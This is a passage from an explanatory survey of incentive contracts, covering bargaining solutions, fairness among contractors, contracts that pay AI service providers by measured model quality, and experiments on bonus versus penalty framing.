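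If the client's budget prevents it from paying more than 60 in any month, the equal-fraction contract is no longer possible, because it pays 69.3 for a good month. The most the client can offer while keeping the gap of 50 is 60 for a good month and 10 for a bad one, which gives the provider 25 and the client 35. The provider's maximum is now 40, which it would get from a flat fee of 50 and low effort, so the fractions are 62.5% for the provider and 78% for the client. A flat fee of 28.8 with low effort would equalise the fractions, but each side would get only 47%, so the parties should accept the unequal fractions. Kıbrıs defines the solution as the outcome whose smaller fraction is largest, and among contracts without lotteries that rule also selects the payments of 60 and 10.

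Finally, the parties must know both maxima reasonably well, though small errors do little harm. If they estimated the provider's maximum at 54 instead of 60 and equalised the fractions on that basis, the provider would get 32.7 and the client 27.3. The true fractions would be 55% for the provider and 61% for the client, and the provider would still make a high effort because the bonus would not have changed.

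### When the division changes the effort

In the running example, Nash's solution and the equal-fraction solution lead to the same work. *Moral Hazard and Bargaining over Incentive Contracts* (Dittrich and Städter, 2014) shows that they lead to different work when effort can vary continuously. The paper studies a firm and a worker, who correspond to the client and the provider. Effort $e$ produces output worth $e^a$ and costs the provider $ce$. A court can verify neither effort nor output, but the parties can base the contract on a yes-or-no signal that is favourable with probability $e^g$. The exponents $a$ and $g$ are between 0 and 1, and a higher $g$ means the signal responds more strongly to effort.

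If the provider receives a bonus for a favourable signal and no fixed fee, the bonus that leads it to choose effort $e$ gives the two sides

$$\text{client: } e^a - \frac{ce}{g}, \qquad \text{provider: } \left(\frac{1}{g} - 1\right)ce.$$

The provider's payoff rises with effort. A client that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer therefore asks for too little effort, to limit the rent it pays. Until effort reaches the first-best level, the efficient way to raise the provider's payoff is a larger bonus, which also increases effort. Beyond that point, the client adds a fixed fee instead.

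The table shows this for $a = 0.5$, $g = 0.6$ and $c = 1$, with payoffs scaled so that the first-best total is 100. The client's maximum is then 60 and the provider's is 100.

| How the parties settle the contract | Effort, as a share of the first best | Client | Provider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client makes a final offer | 36% | 60 | 24 | 84 |
| Nash's solution | 81% | 45 | 54 | 99 |
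| Equal-fraction solution | 94% | 37.5 | 62.4 | 99.9 |

Dittrich and Städter prove that when the two sides have equal bargaining power, the equal-fraction solution always leads to at least as much effort as Nash's. In this example, though, it raises the total by less than 1%. Most of the improvement comes from the provider having any bargaining power, and the choice between the two solutions mainly affects how the two sides divide the money.

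The ranking reverses if the provider has little bargaining power. Dittrich and Städter weight each side by its bargaining power in both solutions, with the two weights adding up to 1. Nash's solution leads to more effort if the provider's weight is below a critical value, which is never above about 0.37 and is 0.32 with the numbers in the table. If the provider's weight is 0.2, its effort is 52% of the first best under Nash's solution and 37% under the equal-fraction solution.

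These results assume that both sides are risk neutral, that payments to the provider cannot fall below zero and that both sides get nothing if talks fail. They also assume that both sides know how effort affects costs, output and the signal. Dittrich and Städter add the assumption that output responds to effort no more strongly than the signal does, since otherwise the first best would leave the client with a loss. They studied the equal-fraction solution partly because it had fitted the results of several bargaining experiments and a study of the French labour market better than Nash's solution had.

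The same effect appears in the variant of the running example in which high effort costs 33. A client with all the power settles for low effort, so its maximum is 40, while the provider's is 57. A bonus of 57.5 induces high effort and gives each side about 59% of its maximum, which is 23.5 for the client and 33.5 for the provider. The total rises from 40 to 57, but the client loses 16.5. The provider would be willing to compensate the client, but under limited liability it cannot pay in advance.

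### Fairness among several providers

A client with several contractors also has to consider how the contractors will compare their contracts. *Fair Contracts* (Ishiguro, 2011) calls a set of contracts fair if it is efficient given that the client can't observe effort, no contractor would prefer another's pay scheme, everyone has a reason to participate, and a better result never earns less pay. Such contracts often give risk-averse providers a fixed wage, so these providers put in as little effort as possible.

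An example with two contractors of different ability shows where the conflict comes from. Each has a good month 90% of the time with high effort and 50% of the time with low effort. High effort costs the abler contractor an extra 16 and the other an extra 24, so the bonus for a good month must be worth at least 40 to the first and 60 to the second. Because both dislike risk, it is efficient for the client to give each the smallest bonus that induces high effort.

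The abler contractor would earn an average of 54 from the other contractor's bonus but only 36 from its own, so its fixed pay must be at least 18 higher to prevent envy. The less able contractor does no better under its own contract than it would by making a low effort and collecting an average bonus of 30. Under the abler contractor's scheme, it would make a low effort and collect an average bonus of 20, so it will be envious if the abler contractor's fixed pay is more than 10 higher. Both conditions cannot be met, so the client cannot prevent envy while getting high effort efficiently from both contractors.

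Under Ishiguro's conditions on how abilities differ, if five such contractors each choose between two levels of effort, at least four must receive a fixed wage. If the contractors are nearly alike and each one's effort makes the others' effort more valuable, all five must receive one.

This depends on putting efficiency first. Ishiguro also considers an organisation that first rules out all contracts that cause envy and then chooses the best of the rest. In the example, it could offer both contractors a bonus of 60 and the same fixed pay. Neither would envy the other and both would work hard, but the abler one would bear more risk. This is worthwhile if high effort is valuable enough. Ishiguro therefore predicts, contrary to what one might expect, that organisations that put equity first will use stronger incentives.

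The result doesn't count against equal fractions between one client and one provider, because a lone provider has nobody else's contract to envy. But a client that treats its contractors alike should check how that policy affects their effort. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) surveys later work showing that, with $n$ contractors, keeping pay equitable can reduce the client's best payoff by a factor that grows in proportion to $\ln n / \ln \ln n$. This factor grows very slowly but has no upper limit.

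### Maxima that depend on private figures

The provider's costs affect both sides' maximum payoffs, and usually only the provider knows them. Suppose it claims that both effort levels cost 10 more than they do. The bonus stays at 50, because the difference between the two costs is unchanged. The client's maximum is still 45, while the provider's appears to be 50. Equal fractions would give the client 23.7 and the provider an apparent 26.3. Because the provider never incurs the invented cost, it would really get 36.3, which is 2 more than if it had reported its costs truthfully.

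The provider would gain more from this lie under Nash's solution, which would divide the apparent total of 50 equally and leave the provider 5 better off. But the equal-fraction solution is not always safer. If the provider overstated only the cost of high effort, by 5, it would gain about 2.5 under either solution. The client could also lie, and would gain 4.4 under equal fractions by claiming that a good month was worth 90 instead of 100.

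Either side may also misstate its attitude to risk. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union negotiating with a candidate country that wants a high tariff on imports from the Union. If neither side minds risk, both solutions set the tariff at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example where the candidate dislikes risk, the tariff falls to 0.33 under Nash's solution and 0.38 under equal fractions. The candidate would therefore gain by pretending not to mind risk, as would a service provider bargaining over its fee.

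One remedy is to base the maxima on figures that both sides can check, such as published prices for computing or an audit of the provider's wages. A mediator who knows none of the figures can still help if the parties know each other's. Hervé Moulin showed in 1984 how to do this with a game:

1. Each side bids a number between 0 and 1.
2. The higher bidder proposes a division.
3. If the other side refuses, it gets its own maximum with a probability equal to the winning bid. Otherwise there is no deal.

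If the provider won with a bid of 0.7, it would have to offer the client at least 0.7 × 45 = 31.5, leaving itself only 28.5. If the provider bid less than 4/7 and the client bid 4/7, the client would win but would have to offer the provider 4/7 of the provider's maximum. When both bid 4/7, neither can gain by changing its bid. The game doesn't help a client that has no idea of the provider's costs, because the client wouldn't know what to bid.

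*Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses that harder problem for a seller with one item and several buyers. Only the buyers know what the item is worth to them, but everyone knows how likely each value is. The seller can therefore calculate average payoffs in advance and give both sides the same fraction of their best average payoff. The paper considers only sales rules under which buyers do best by reporting their values truthfully, and proves that equal fractions then secure at least half of the best possible total. This follows from the coin toss, because each side gets at least half of its maximum and the two maxima add up to at least the best total.

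In the same setting, Nash's solution can secure almost none of the best total, but only because it multiplies the payoffs of every individual buyer. If it multiplies just two numbers, the seller's revenue and the buyers' combined gain, it also secures about half in the large markets where the original version fails. The comparison therefore gives little reason to prefer equal fractions when there is one client and one provider. The auction model also leaves out hidden effort. The idea of defining the maxima as averages over the costs that the client considers possible still carries over, as does the warning that getting truthful reports may use up part of the gain.

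### A client strong enough to refuse

Even with perfect information, a client that can make a final offer has no obvious reason to accept 25.7 when it could have 45. Sharing would not create more value, since the total is 60 either way.

Learning algorithms that can set the terms behave in much the same way. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) simulates an adviser that sees a whole map and a collector that sees only the squares around it. In one setting, both wanted the same objects, and each averaged a reward of 53.7 when advice was free. When the adviser could demand a share of the collector's reward, its average rose to 78.5 and the collector's fell to 6.3. The collector still had reason to accept, because it averaged −20.8 without advice. The combined reward fell from 107 to 85.

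A better alternative to the contract protected the collector somewhat. When the collector could see about half the map, it averaged 11.7 without advice and 20.1 with a contract. A service provider with other customers is similarly protected because its fallback payoff fraction $d_i$ is higher, so the client has to offer more before the provider will sign.

A strong client may also do badly by keeping too much of the reward. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) trained a principal, which corresponds to the client, to offer a share of the rewards to two agents collecting coins. A principal trained only to maximise its own wealth learned to offer too little, and the combined wealth of all three was 3.4. When the principal was also penalised for unequal wealth, it learned to offer nearly equal contracts. The combined wealth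 was then 45.5, and even the poorest agent had 14.7.

That comparison makes fairness look better than it should, because the greedy principal failed to maximize its own payoff. A principal that could calculate its best offer would have left the agents enough to keep them working. A fixed share that ignored fairness also produced a combined wealth of 45.5. The experiment is better evidence that a client unsure of its provider's limits should leave a margin than that it should aim for equal fractions.

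Babaioff and colleagues give a longer-term reason for sharing: both sides of a market may leave if they think its terms are unfair. This could matter to a client that needs the same provider next year, particularly if a replacement would take months to learn the client's systems, but it matters little when ten providers bid for every contract.

Such a client can still use payoff fractions to describe its contract. In the weighted version that Dittrich and Städter use, the ratio of the two fractions equals the ratio of the two sides' bargaining power. In the running example, a client with three times the provider's power would get 41.5, or 92% of its maximum, and the provider would get 18.5, or 31% of its maximum. The fixed fee would be only 3.5, but the bonus would still be 50 and the provider would still make a high effort.

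## Contracts for AI services tested on model data

The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 in the running example are invented, and a client that buys server maintenance would struggle to find the real ones. AI models are easier to measure, because anyone with access to two of them can give both the same thousand questions and count the correct answers. Since 2023, several research groups have used such counts in contract models to calculate what it would cost to get a provider to use the better AI model.

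### Paying for a trained model

*Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) considers a client that hires a provider to train a model, such as a hospital that needs a model to decide which patients to admit. The provider chooses how many labelled examples to train it on and pays for each one, but the hospital cannot see how many it used. The hospital tests the model on cases it has kept back and pays according to how many the model gets right.

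In an example with three contracts of equal budget, an all-or-nothing payment for clearing an accuracy threshold works better than a flat payment or one proportional to accuracy. Saig and colleagues prove that a threshold contract needs the smallest budget if better results are always stronger evidence of more data and extra data has diminishing returns of a certain kind. Without such conditions, no known algorithm can quickly find even the best all-or-nothing contract in every case.

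The size of the hospital's test matters a lot. Suppose the provider already has enough data to reach 75% accuracy and could reach 80% by spending another $20,000.

| Cases in the test | Correct answers needed | Chance of payment with more data | Chance without | Payment needed | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78 | 74% | 29% | $44,200 | $32,700 |
| 1,000 | 776 | 97% | 3% | $21,200 | $20,600 |

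The provider earns a rent of $12,700 when the test uses 100 cases but only $600 when it uses 1,000, so the hospital should be willing to pay up to about $12,000 for the larger test.

To set the threshold, the hospital needs to know how accuracy depends on the amount of data, but it is hiring the provider partly to find that out. It can estimate the relationship by training models on a few examples and extrapolating. Saig and colleagues tried this on a database of learning curves, which record how accuracy grows with data. They found that the resulting thresholds generally performed well, but they also describe cases where such contracts fail. If the hospital overestimates the benefit of more data, it may set a threshold that the provider is unlikely to reach, and the provider may give up.

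### Contracts as statistical tests

A statistical test uses a result to decide between two explanations. The same study showed that, when the provider has two options, designing the contract with the smallest prize is equivalent to designing the best test. The running example shows why:

1. Treat a good month as a sign of high effort and a bad month as a sign of low effort.
2. This test makes two kinds of error. A provider that makes a low effort passes half the time, which is a false positive rate of 0.5. One that makes a high effort fails a tenth of the time, which is a false negative rate of 0.1.
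3. High effort raises the chance of passing by 0.4, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates.
4. The provider chooses high effort if 0.4 times the prize covers the extra cost of 20, so the prize must be at least 50.

Write $b$ for the extra cost of the better option, FP and FN for the two error rates, and TP for the chance that a provider that chose the better option passes. Then

$$\text{smallest prize} = \frac{b}{1 - (\text{FP} + \text{FN})}, \qquad \text{average payment} = \frac{b}{1 - \text{FP}/\text{TP}}.$$

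With the numbers above, the average payment is 20 / (1 − 0.5/0.9) = 45, as before. A client with a tight payment limit should choose the test with the smallest sum of errors, while one that wants to minimize its average payment should choose the test with the smallest ratio of false to true positives. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the sum of errors is smallest when the test accepts exactly the results that are more likely under high effort.

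### When the provider can serve a cheaper model

A provider that charges per token is paid the same for each token whichever model generates it, so it can raise its profit by quietly using a cheaper model. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) extends the link between contracts and hypothesis testing to this problem. In the paper, the client knows how often each model achieves each quality score. It doesn't know what the models cost to run, except that the best costs at most $b$ more than the cheapest.

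The contract therefore has to work for every pattern of costs within that limit. Saig and colleagues prove that both formulas still hold if the client uses the error rates for the cheaper model that is hardest to distinguish from the best one. If the true extra cost could be anything from 15 to 20, for example, the prize is at most a third larger than it needs to be. Mixing models doesn't help the provider, because if it sends 5% of requests to a small model, it saves 5% of the extra cost but also loses 5% of the extra pay.

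Researchers calculated contracts for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They estimated running costs from the models' energy use and typical electricity prices. On two sets of programming problems, the client paid only for code that passed its tests. When the client didn't know the provider's costs, the payment was 14.9% higher on the easier set and 14.7% higher on the harder one. The payment was larger for the easier set because the biggest model outperformed the others by less there.

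They also used 80 conversation prompts, on which GPT-4 had scored each model's answers from 1 to 10. The table shows two contracts, in dollars per million tokens, for a client that does not know the costs.

| Client's aim | Average payment | Highest payment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average payment | 4.82 | 12.20 | 5.98 |
| Lowest maximum payment | 5.48 | 6.63 | 1.83 |

The contract with the lowest average payment rewards only top scores, so a provider that always uses the largest model still goes unpaid about 60% of the time. The other contract pays nothing for the worst answers, a base rate for most and extra for the best. It costs the client 14% more on average but is much easier for a provider to accept. Saig and colleagues report that when the client doesn't know the provider's costs, this contract's maximum payment rises by only 1.7%, but the amounts they give,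 6.16 and 6.63, differ by almost 8%.

Electricity is only part of the cost of running a model, so the dollar amounts are much less reliable than the comparison between contracts. Saig and colleagues also caution that real requests are far more varied than benchmark questions.

### Choosing both a model and a number of tokens

Sreenivas and Larson add a second hidden choice. After picking a model, their provider decides how many tokens to spend. The accuracy from $x$ tokens is

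$$q(x) = M(1 - e^{-kx}),$$

where $M$ is the model's highest possible accuracy and $k$ is how quickly it gets there. Each token costs $c$, and the client pays the provider a share $\alpha$ of the value of the accuracy. The provider adds tokens until the next one would cost more than it earns, which results in an accuracy of

$$M\left(1 - \frac{\tau}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \tau = \frac{c}{Mk}.$$

If the share is below $\tau$, the provider loses money on even the first token. Above it, the provider's profit is $M[\alpha - \tau - \tau\ln(\alpha/\tau)]$, minus the cost of any tokens the model must generate before it gets anything right.

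A small, cheap model usually becomes profitable for the provider at a lower share than a large one. As the share rises, the large model's higher accuracy matters more. The two models are equally profitable at a share $\theta$, and above it the provider uses the large one. If the client could choose the model, its best share would be $\sqrt{\tau}$. Because it can't, it has to offer at least $\theta$ to get the large model. It therefore compares its payoff from the best share that gets the small model with its payoff from the larger of $\sqrt{\tau}$ and $\theta$.

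The table applies these formulas to two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on competition mathematics problems. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 to the client. A token costs 0.005 for the small model and 0.02 for the large one.

| Provider's share | Model it uses | Tokens per answer | Accuracy | Provider's profit | Client keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Small | 510 | 43% | 3 | 37 |
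| Just under 37% | Small | 690 | 47% | 14 | 30 |
| 37% | Large | 590 | 70% | 14 | 45 |
| 100% | Large | 800 | 78% | 62 | 0 |

The best linear contract pays the provider a 37% share. Raising the share from 14% to just under 37% raises accuracy by only four points, but the last small increase to 37% adds another 23. If the client could check which model the provider used, it would pay only 23% and keep 49. Because it can't check, it keeps about 4 less.

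When Sreenivas and Larson had a learning algorithm play the provider, it switched from the small model at 41% instead of the 37% given by the formula. A client that offered 37% would have got the small model and kept only 30, while one that offered 41% when 37% was enough would still have kept 42. Since offering too little costs the client far more than offering too much, a client that is unsure of $\theta$ should add a margin to its offer.

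For some pairs of models, no share would have made the provider switch. One DeepSeek reasoning model, for example, needed almost 1,000 tokens before it got any of the mathematics problems right, so the provider would always have chosen the small Llama model instead. The researchers set the token costs themselves, and for most pairs they chose the larger model's cost so that a switch would occur. Their results therefore show how to find the critical share, but not how often one would exist at real prices. The researchers also assume that the client can check accuracy for free.

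### Buying a closer inspection

Checking an answer can cost far more than producing it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of paying for a second opinion to real answers. The client first looks at a cheap signal, then decides whether to pay for a closer inspection.

The data cover 805 prompts and three OpenAI models. The cheap signal is whether the answer is at least 250 characters long. An inspection compares the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo and costs $0.30. The researchers assume an answer is worth $2 to the client if it wins the comparison and nothing if it loses. They use OpenAI's public prices as the provider's costs.

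Under the best contract, the client pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it. The client inspects every short answer and pays $0.47 if the answer wins the comparison and nothing if it loses. The payments and profits in this table follow from the published probabilities.

| Model | Cost per answer | Short answers | Short answers that win | Average payment | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
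| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03¢ | 21% | 22% | 4.5¢ | 4.51¢ |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03¢ | 10% | 39% | 4.5¢ | 4.51¢ |
| GPT-4o | 0.47¢ | 11% | 46% | 5.0¢ | 4.58¢ |

The provider earns slightly more with GPT-4o. An answer from GPT-4o is worth $1.08 to the client on average. After paying about 5 cents to the provider and 3 cents for inspections, the client keeps $1.00, 14% more than it could get from the best contract that doesn't adapt to the signal. Inspecting every answer would leave the client with at most $0.78. Payment based on length alone cannot motivate the provider to use GPT-4o, because the provider could produce the same proportion of short answers by sending nine in ten requests to GPT-4o mini and the rest to GPT-3.5.

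The incentive depends on very few answers. Out of 805 answers, GPT-4o produced about 41 that were both short and better than the comparison answer, and GPT-4o mini produced about 31. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the prompts, the adaptive contract did better in 90% of the samples, by 1.5% to 21%.

A provider could also exploit the contract by telling GPT-4o mini to keep every answer short. If 39% of those answers still won the comparison, the provider would earn an average of 18 cents per answer, more than three times what it earns with GPT-4o. The client would pay for an inspection every time and keep only about 30 cents per answer. The analysis rules this out by assuming that the provider can only choose among three language models with their usual behavior.

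In a second study, on 500 programming tasks, GPT-5 solved 65% and GPT-5 mini solved 60% at about an eighth of the cost. Under the researchers' main assumption about the cost of a test, the client's best plan was to run three tests and then decide from the results whether to run another 17. More tests generally reduced the provider's rent, as in the hospital example. Saig and colleagues assume that the client always wants GPT-5, but at these costs many clients would reasonably choose GPT-5 mini.

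### Clients who can leave at any time

These contracts cover a fixed amount of work, but most clients of AI services can cancel a subscription or stop sending requests whenever they like. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) show in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* that this freedom can destroy the provider's incentive.

For a fixed number of tasks, the contract with the lowest average payment is a single prize that the provider earns only if every task succeeds. If the client instead leaves after the first failure, every record ends with a failure. The provider then never collects the prize, however good its model is, so it does better with the cheaper model.

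Paying for each success has the opposite weakness. A client that wants one mathematical proof leaves once it has one, so the provider receives one payment whichever model it uses and chooses the model with the lowest cost per success. On a set of 50 programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% for $27.03 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% for $8.05. Each success cost about 89 cents with Opus and 32 cents with Sonnet. Raising the payment would not help, because the provider would get the increase with either model.

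In the solution of Velasevic and colleagues, the provider receives a fixed payment when the client leaves, provided that its whole record is at least as likely with the better model as with the cheaper one. In the running example, a bad month is five times as likely with the cheaper model, and a good month is 1.8 times as likely with the better one. The provider therefore needs about three good months for every bad one to receive the payment.

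If the client leaves after the first bad month, the provider gets paid if at least three good months came before it. The chance of that is 73% with high effort and 12.5% with low effort. High effort also keeps the client for ten months on average instead of two, so it costs the provider 300 in total instead of 20. The payment must be at least

$$\frac{300 - 20}{0.729 - 0.125} \approx 464.$$

The provider then expects a profit of 38 over the whole relationship at either effort level. If the client might use another rule for leaving, the payment has to be large enough to maintain the incentive under the rule that weakens it most. For the two Claude models, the extra cost of this protection grew with the maximum length of the contract.

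In this example, a provider that always makes a high effort still goes unpaid 27% of the time. The client can make the test more lenient, but it then has to offer a larger payment, because a provider that makes a low effort will also pass more often.

Velasevic and colleagues also describe a test for clients that don't know how each model performs. The test uses a running total that starts at 1, falls after results above a promised level and rises after results below it. If the provider keeps its average quality at the promised level, there is at most a 5% chance that the total is above 20 when the client leaves. The client still needs figures for both models to decide how much to pay.

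A contract designed to favour Claude Sonnet 4.5 over Claude Sonnet 3.7 also made Sonnet 4.5 more profitable than every other Claude model in the data. The theory does not guarantee this, and the data are limited. With 50 tasks, the gap of 11 percentage points between Opus and Sonnet 3.7 is only five or six tasks.

### The provider's cheapest routing and the client's best

Many clients pay a flat subscription and nothing for results. The provider decides which model handles each request, which is called routing. In *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, Mahmood (2026) studies a provider with a fast standard model and a slower reasoning model. After a failure, the client can try again or give up. If the client gives up, the provider suffers a penalty, such as the risk of losing the subscription.

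Mahmood defines the misalignment gap as the client's payoff under its best routing minus its payoff under the provider's cheapest routing. When both models are worth waiting for, the client keeps trying until it succeeds. The provider then prefers the model with the lower computing cost per success, while the client prefers the one with the lower cost of waiting per success.

| Model | Chance of success | Computing cost per try | Waiting cost per try | Computing cost per success | Waiting cost per success |
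|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 1¢ | 4¢ | 2¢ | 8¢ |
| Reasoning | 90% | 3¢ | 5¢ | 3.3¢ | 5.6¢ |

The provider uses the standard model, and the gap is 2.4 cents per task.

The gap can be far larger if the provider loses little when the client gives up. If the penalty is only 1 cent, the provider could slow the service until the client stops after one failed try. Its average cost would fall from 2 cents to 1.5 cents, while the client would lose more than 92 cents. According to Mahmood, such a slowdown benefits the provider whenever the penalty is no more than its lowest cost per success. Clients can protect themselves by cancelling readily or insisting on choosing the model.

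Mahmood's results are theoretical and include no measurements of real models. The Claude figures cover the computing side of the comparison, and they imply that a subscription provider with those two models would prefer 3.7 Sonnet if the client were willing to keep trying. They don't measure how much waiting hurts the client, so the size of the gap can't be calculated from them. Mahmood's model also assumes that the client knows the routing policy, which providers usually keep secret.

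### Making liability equal to damage

In a firm, an employee often decides whether an AI system's work is good enough to use. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, propose the OutcomeShare contract, which covers the employee as well as the provider. The firm pays the provider a share of the value of work that passes an independent check, and the employee gets a bonus from the same value. If an audit finds that the employee approved defective work, they pay a fine.

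The fine times the chance of an audit should equal the damage from a defect. If a defect costs the firm $200 and the firm audits one delivery in four, the fine should be $800. An employee then has reason to spend $30 of time on a check that makes a defect 20 percentage points less likely, because the check saves $40 in expected fines, the same as the expected damage it prevents. With rarer audits, the required fine quickly becomes unrealistic, reaching $4,000 at one audit in 20.

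Xu and colleagues tested the idea with language models playing the employees. They instructed some to use as many tokens as possible and others to get correct results cheaply, then calculated what a firm would earn each week under assumed salaries and task values.

| Instruction and contract | Correct deliveries | Defective deliveries | Provider's revenue | Firm's profit | Employee's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
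| Use many tokens, pay per token | 9.8 | 15.6 | $2 | −$5,429 | $2,400 |
| Get results cheaply, pay per token | 38.3 | 61.3 | $3 | −$14,746 | $2,400 |
| Get results cheaply, OutcomeShare | 19.4 | 2.9 | $535 | $275 | $3,443 |

Compared with paying per token for the same work, OutcomeShare stopped 95% of defective deliveries but also half of the correct ones. The calculation held the AI's work fixed and changed only what the employee chose to deliver, so the result supports careful checking more than it supports sharing value with the provider. The firm's profit is also uncertain, because the estimated range includes losses and the sorting of good work from bad relies on a hypothetical inspection tool.

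On one set of programming tasks, telling the employees to economise cut token use by more than half and left overall success at about 48%, but success on the hardest tasks fell from 40% to 25%.

### What the client has to measure

All of these contracts require the client to score results, but they differ in what else it needs to know.

| Contract | What the client measures | What it must know in advance | Provider's rent in the examples |
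|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a trained model | Accuracy on held-back cases | How accuracy grows with data | $12,700 with 100 cases, $600 with 1,000 |
| Statistical contract | A quality score for each answer | How each model scores, and a limit on the extra cost | Higher with three levels of pay, by $0.66 per million tokens |
| Share of value | Average accuracy | Each model's accuracy and token cost | 14, with computing costs of 12 |
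| Adaptive contract | Length, then quality for some answers | How each model scores at both stages, and its cost | 4.6¢ on an answer that costs 0.47¢ |
| Anytime contract | Every result until it leaves | How both models score and what they cost | 38, with costs of 300 |
| OutcomeShare | Verified value and defects | The damage from a defect and the chance of an audit | At most $535 a week, before computing costs |

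Paying the provider a share of the value gives it about a quarter of the total gain, because the client also pays for accuracy that the small model would have reached. The adaptive contract gives the provider only about 4%, even though the provider's rent is ten times its cost. The client pays little under that contract mainly because GPT-4o's answers cost so little compared with their assumed value.

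*PACT* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) addresses a different problem, in which the provider doesn't know what the client needs. The provider offers a menu of service levels, each with its own price, designed so that each client does best by choosing the level meant for it. A level's quality depends on both client satisfaction and response time, and its cost to the provider includes possible liability for harm. A company guarding critical infrastructure would choose a higher level than someone monitoring a home network. The provider learns what the client wants from this choice, but the paper assumes that the provider will deliver the level it sold.

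### From calculated choices to real firms

In all these studies, the researchers modelled the provider as maximising its profit from the contract. The learning algorithms of Sreenivas and Larson show that a profit-seeking provider could find its best response by trial and error, but they can't show whether a company would look for it. A real provider might use its best model to protect its reputation, even under a flat fee. It might also lack the spare computing capacity to respond to a bonus.

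The simulations by Xu and colleagues do not establish whether stating a goal is enough to change behaviour. Most of their simulated employees received detailed instructions on when to continue and when to stop. When the instructions stated only the goal, average success did not change, and the gain in efficiency was too small to distinguish from zero.

Costs are another weak point, since only the provider knows them. OpenAI's prices include whatever profit it makes, so GPT-4o may cost less to run than the adaptive contract assumes, in which case the client would overpay. If GPT-4o's true extra cost were much higher than assumed, the provider would switch to a cheaper model and the client would lose most of the benefit.

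Most clients also cannot write their own terms. Velasevic and colleagues assume that the client has enough bargaining power to do so, alone or with others. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if a few providers come to dominate the market, only large clients will be able to negotiate payment by results. They also describe a scenario in which such pricing spreads because clients like it, and cite Amazon's 2026 guidance. It suggests paying an AI recruiter for each successful candidate it screens and each person hired. Because this guidance comes from a supplier, it is weak evidence that clients buy on those terms.

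Finally, the calculations assume that the client scores the work honestly. Under the adaptive contract, a client that marked every short answer as a failure would save about 2.4 cents per answer. The provider would see only that it was earning less than expected, which could also result from bad luck. A provider that accepted such a contract would want to see the scores or have a third party do the scoring.

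## Controlled experiments on bonuses, penalties and fairness

The calculations so far assume that a provider chooses the option with the largest expected profit. If so, whether a client calls the same payments a bonus or a penalty should not change the provider's effort. Economists have tested this in experiments in which people play the provider, and have found that wording and fairness can matter as well as money.

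### The same pay in different words

*Bonus versus Penalty* (Hannan, Hoffman and Moser, 2005) is the best-known early test of the two kinds of contract. According to a research review in IZA World of Labor, 68 MBA students played employees of an imaginary company, and each chose a number to represent their effort. A higher number made the company more likely to meet its production target but cost the student money. One group had a salary of $20 and a bonus of $10 if the company met the target. The other had a salary of $30 and lost $10 if the company missed it. Both contracts therefore paid $30 for success and $20 for failure, but the students with the penalty chose 74% of the maximum effort on average, compared with 57% for those with the bonus.

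Hannan and colleagues attribute the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than missing an equal gain. Perceived fairness had an opposite but weaker effect. The students generally thought the bonus contract fairer, and those who thought their contract fair chose more effort.

Loss aversion would make penalties a bargain for the client in the running example. Suppose the contractor weighs losses 1.5 times as heavily as equal gains and thinks of its fee as already earned. The client offers a fee of 35 with a penalty of 33.3 for a bad month. The contractor weighs that penalty as if it were 50, which is just enough to induce high effort, and the client pays only 31.7 on average. If the client described the same payments as a fee of 1.7 and a bonus of 33.3, the contractor would reduce its effort, because a bonus must be 50 to induce high effort.

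Later experiments mostly found smaller effects. The table gives several from IZA World of Labor's review, followed by one from *Bonus versus Penalty* (de Quidt, Fallucchi and colleagues, 2016), which recruited 853 online workers to turn words into number codes.

| Participants | Reward at stake | Measure | With a bonus | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 MBA students | $10 | Chosen effort, as a share of the maximum | 57% | 74% |
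| 131 people in Burkina Faso | Part of their pay | Spelling mistakes found in exam papers | 81% | 84% |
| 83 students | A T-shirt | Productivity at a task | – | 7 points higher |
| Workers at a Chinese electronics factory | 80 yuan a week | Output | – | About 1% higher |
| 274 online workers, target not announced | $1.50 | Words encoded in ten minutes | 40 | 41 |
| 579 online workers, target announced | $1.50 | Words encoded in ten minutes | 39 | 38 |

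Neither difference among the online workers was statistically significant. Sample size is unlikely to be the reason, because in the group that didn't know the target, the experiment had a 98% chance of detecting an effect as large as the average in comparable earlier experiments. Some evidence suggests that the most loss-averse workers did more under a penalty, but the others seem to have ignored the wording.

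*The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that explains part of the disagreement. Across 26 experiments, penalty wording raised performance by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratories but by only 0.02 in real workplaces and schools. The laboratory effect also fell to about 0.02 after a correction for publication bias, which arises because small experiments are easier to publish when their results are striking. Some field tests do favour penalties. In nine American schools, for example, test scores rose when teachers received $4,000 in advance and had to repay some or all of it if their pupils did badly, but not when teachers could earn the same money at the end of the year.

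### Car dealers who had to give the money back

The participants in Pierce and colleagues' own experiment were firms. A car manufacturer set its dealers monthly targets for two groups of models, based on past sales. A dealer that reached 110% of a group's target earned a bonus of $700 or $800, depending on the group, for every car in that group sold that month. For an average dealer, the car that reached the threshold was therefore worth $22,300 in one group and $12,000 in the other. Dealers' monthly sales already bunched around the thresholds before the experiment, as the theory of threshold contracts predicts.

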